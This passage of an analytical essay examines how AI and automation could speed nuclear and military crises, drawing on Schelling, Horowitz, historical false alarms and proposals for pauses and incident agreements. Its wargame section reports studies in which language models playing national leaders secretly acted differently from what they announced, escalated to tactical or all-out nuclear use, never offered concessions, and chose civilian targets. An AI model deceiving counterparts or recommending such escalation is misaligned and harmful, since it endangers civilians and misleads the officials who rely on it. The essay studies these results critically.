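The chance is 10% when *k* is 0.5, 25% when *k* is 0.8, and 50% when *k* is 0.9. At that point, waiting is no longer better than a deliberate attack. A government with half an hour to check an alarm against a second sensor can keep *k* low, but one with three minutes may have to choose between acting on the first alarm and not acting at all.

Poor warning also increases the gain from a surprise attack. Let *q* be the chance that a country recognises a real attack in time to respond. In Schelling's model, an attacker gains from surprise only if the warning fails, so a country that attacks alone gains 0.5 × (1 − *q*) on average, and its victim loses the same amount.

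| Chance of recognising an attack in time | Value of attacking alone | Waiting is better until the chance of enemy attack reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

Schelling did not model warning time in minutes, but faster missiles would lower *q* unless the defender also detected attacks and made decisions faster. The decision to attack also depends on how much a surprise attack would gain. If a successful one meant a gain of 0.9 for the attacker and a loss of 0.9 for the victim, a country with no warning would do better to attack once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 10%.

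A country can benefit from being less able to launch a surprise attack. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. By this reasoning, the United States might benefit if China had better warning radars. AI that helps the United States find China's hidden missile launchers would have the opposite effect, because it would give China more reason to fear a first strike.

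### Why each side automates

In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", the American political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an introduction to his talk on the subject, highlights the weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a report on one of his seminars, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can help a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster. A commander who expects the other side to automate therefore has a reason to automate first.

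Suppose two fleets detect each other at the same moment. Each admiral needs four minutes to approve a shot, and a missile takes two minutes to arrive. If one fleet switches to software that fires after ten seconds, it can hit the other before the other's admiral has decided, so the second fleet switches too. Neither fleet then has an advantage, and both admirals have lost the four minutes in which they might have realised that the encounter was an accident.

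This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both fleets would be safer if neither automated, but each does better by automating, no matter what the other does. In Schelling's table, by contrast, each side prefers to wait if it trusts the other to wait. Reassurance may be enough to keep the peace in that case, but the two admirals would also need a way to enforce an agreement not to automate.

The danger in these crises depends largely on how much a country loses by responding late. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz argues that governments are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Schelling made a similar point in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (December 1960), which called for forces able to survive an attack, so that they need not go off "like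 a match in a fireworks factory". A government that fears losing its missiles may adopt launch on warning, firing them before the enemy's warheads land. It may also pre-delegate authority to use them.

Horowitz thinks the danger is real but easy to exaggerate. Armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them, so both have reasons to distrust untested software. Nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeat in a conventional war. Finding a mobile launcher also does not guarantee destroying it, because it may move before the weapon arrives. But he expects periods when people trust a new technology more than they should, and these could be the most dangerous. He concedes that it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

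A fast conventional campaign could cause a nuclear crisis without any AI in the nuclear forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported that some Chinese missile bases were responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, and that China, Russia and the United States all appeared to plan non-nuclear attacks on such mixed targets. If American software proposed 50 communications sites as targets in an hour, an officer might approve them all as part of a conventional campaign. China's leaders, seeing their links to nuclear forces fail, could reasonably suspect the start of a nuclear attack. A slower campaign would give the Americans more time to notice the problem and the Chinese more time to ask about it.

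### Defences that need machine speed

Some defences have to act before a person can approve each response. Warship crews set firing rules in advance because a missile may leave them only a minute to react, and attacks on computer networks can move even faster. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. An administrator who needed 20 minutes to approve a block would have been too late to protect nearly all of them. If a state insisted on human approval for every block while its opponents automated their attacks, it would lose control of its own networks.

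Fast automated defense need not threaten other countries. Software that blocks traffic affects the defender's own network, and an administrator can reverse a mistake. But software that retaliates by shutting down a suspected attacker's power grid acts in another country, on a guess about who was responsible. A government can match its opponent's speed in blocking attacks and shooting down missiles while still requiring a person to approve retaliation.

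An enemy might see a large missile shield as preparation for an attack, even if its owner meant it only for defence. A shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles would let 100 through if the enemy fired 1,000. But if the shield's owner had already destroyed all but 50 of those missiles in a first strike, only five would get through.

Faster software can also give leaders more time. If analysts take eight minutes to identify a missile launch and software cuts this to two, leaders gain six minutes. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect some uses of automation to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. The extra time helps only if officials use it to check the alarm, and they could instead decide to launch sooner.

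### Wargames and simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia in which the United States, China and Japan had advanced autonomous systems. Decisions made at machine speed led to quicker escalation, which the players had not intended. The researchers also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Because this was a single game about technology that did not yet exist, it could identify a way for a crisis to escalate out of control but could not show how likely that was.

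Later studies tested real AI models in simulated crises. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, with nuclear signalling at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

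Nine games had no explicit deadline, and 12 had a stated time limit. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest escalation level in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the nineteenth.

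The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's choices, scored at 725 and 950, into all-out nuclear war, while Gemini chose it once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

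These results do not show that faster decisions caused the escalation. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as fear of a first strike or the fall of a regime, so the games with deadlines also had different stakes. He thinks the consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadlines as the cause. Even if he is right, a limit of 20 turns does not give a model less time to think about each turn. The losing side knows when its last chance will come, which makes the limit more like an ultimatum than an incoming missile.

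The game's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model that kept escalating may simply have been playing well. A real leader would also care about the survivors, the economy and what happened after the war.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied the targets that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose in 90 simulated crises. All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Across the models, a score for tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. This suggests that a long exchange can gradually change what a system recommends, but Drinkall did not vary how quickly the models had to decide.

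The models in these studies were off-the-shelf products, and Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he used soon. He acknowledges that no government has proposed letting a chatbot decide on nuclear war. The more realistic danger is that a minister under pressure accepts a model's advice. To study that, researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis with either 10 minutes or two hours for each decision, with and without an AI adviser. They would also need to vary the quality of the advice, since good advice might calm a crisis that bad advice would inflame. The experiment would still be limited because the officials would know that no lives were at stake.

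### Nuclear warning

A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. During that time, staff must detect the launch, assess it and reach the leader. If the leader wants to fire land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them, the crews also need several minutes to launch them. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

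That deadline comes partly from the choice to launch on warning. A leader who trusts the country's submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether warheads land. The country could lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but a false alarm would do no damage.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. The Air Force launched fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. They needed this second source of evidence because more time looking at the false display would not have helped.

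On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning. That is possible, but his superiors would also have had to believe the report and decide to fire.

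Better software might recognise reflected sunlight, but most of its alarms could still be false because real attacks are so rare. A system that never missed an attack but gave one false alarm every 1,000 days would produce about 36 false alarms for each real one if attacks came once a century. About 97% of its alarms would be false. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, almost 80% would still be false. An officer who knew this would have good reason to doubt any single alarm. Horowitz warns that automation bias could make a future Petrov less willing to doubt one. He adds that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones.

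Pre-delegation can preserve a country's ability to retaliate if its leaders are killed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. Accounts differ about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it passed launch authority to local commanders. A leader who trusted such a system could wait before ordering a launch, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. But if its sensors were wrong and communications had failed for some other reason, commanders might receive launch authority when no attack had happened.

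### Ways to slow a crisis

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and then recovered much of the loss within minutes. Regulators found that a large automated sale of futures contracts helped set off the fall. As other buyers withdrew, fast-trading programs passed the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

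The five-second pause in trading gave people almost no time to think, but it interrupted trading between the programs and let new buyers enter. No trader lost anything to a rival by stopping, because the pause applied to everyone. Two armed forces would have to agree on such a pause in advance. For example, they could agree that after any unplanned clash, both would order their autonomous weapons to hold fire for 24 hours.

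Each side would still worry that the other might use the pause to attack. In Schelling's terms, a pause is safest when neither side would gain much from surprise. Compliance is also difficult to check, because satellite images can show a ship but not which mode its software is in. The United States and Russia had a similar problem in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their nuclear missiles at each other. Neither could verify the change, and crews could reverse it within minutes.

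In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as evidence that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. France and Britain have made similar commitments, but he does not list Russia among the states that have. The agreement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself. It does not provide for inspections, set a minimum time for the decision or restrict AI in warning systems, so a president who approved a launch after three minutes on the advice of faulty software would still comply with it.

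The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could help with smaller accidents. If a software fault causes an American drone to ram a Chinese patrol boat, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the call must reach someone with authority before that person has to act. A channel that takes 40 minutes to reach them is useless in a ten-minute missile alert but helpful if China plans to respond the next day. The other side also has to answer the call and believe what it hears. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

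Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would share information about how they deploy machine-learning systems. If the Chinese captain already knew that such drones sometimes go off course, he would have another explanation for the collision. But warning a rival about a weapon's faults may also help the rival defeat it. Schelling faced similar doubts about working with an enemy, and argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, that safeguards against surprise attack can be part of a sound military policy.

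Keeping forces far apart may be the easiest safeguard to verify. If two fleets agreed to stay 300 kilometres apart during a crisis, satellites could confirm it without anyone inspecting software. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would take almost 17 minutes to cover that distance, compared with 100 seconds for 30 kilometres. The extra time would let both commanders examine a suspicious radar track, and perhaps call each other, before firing.
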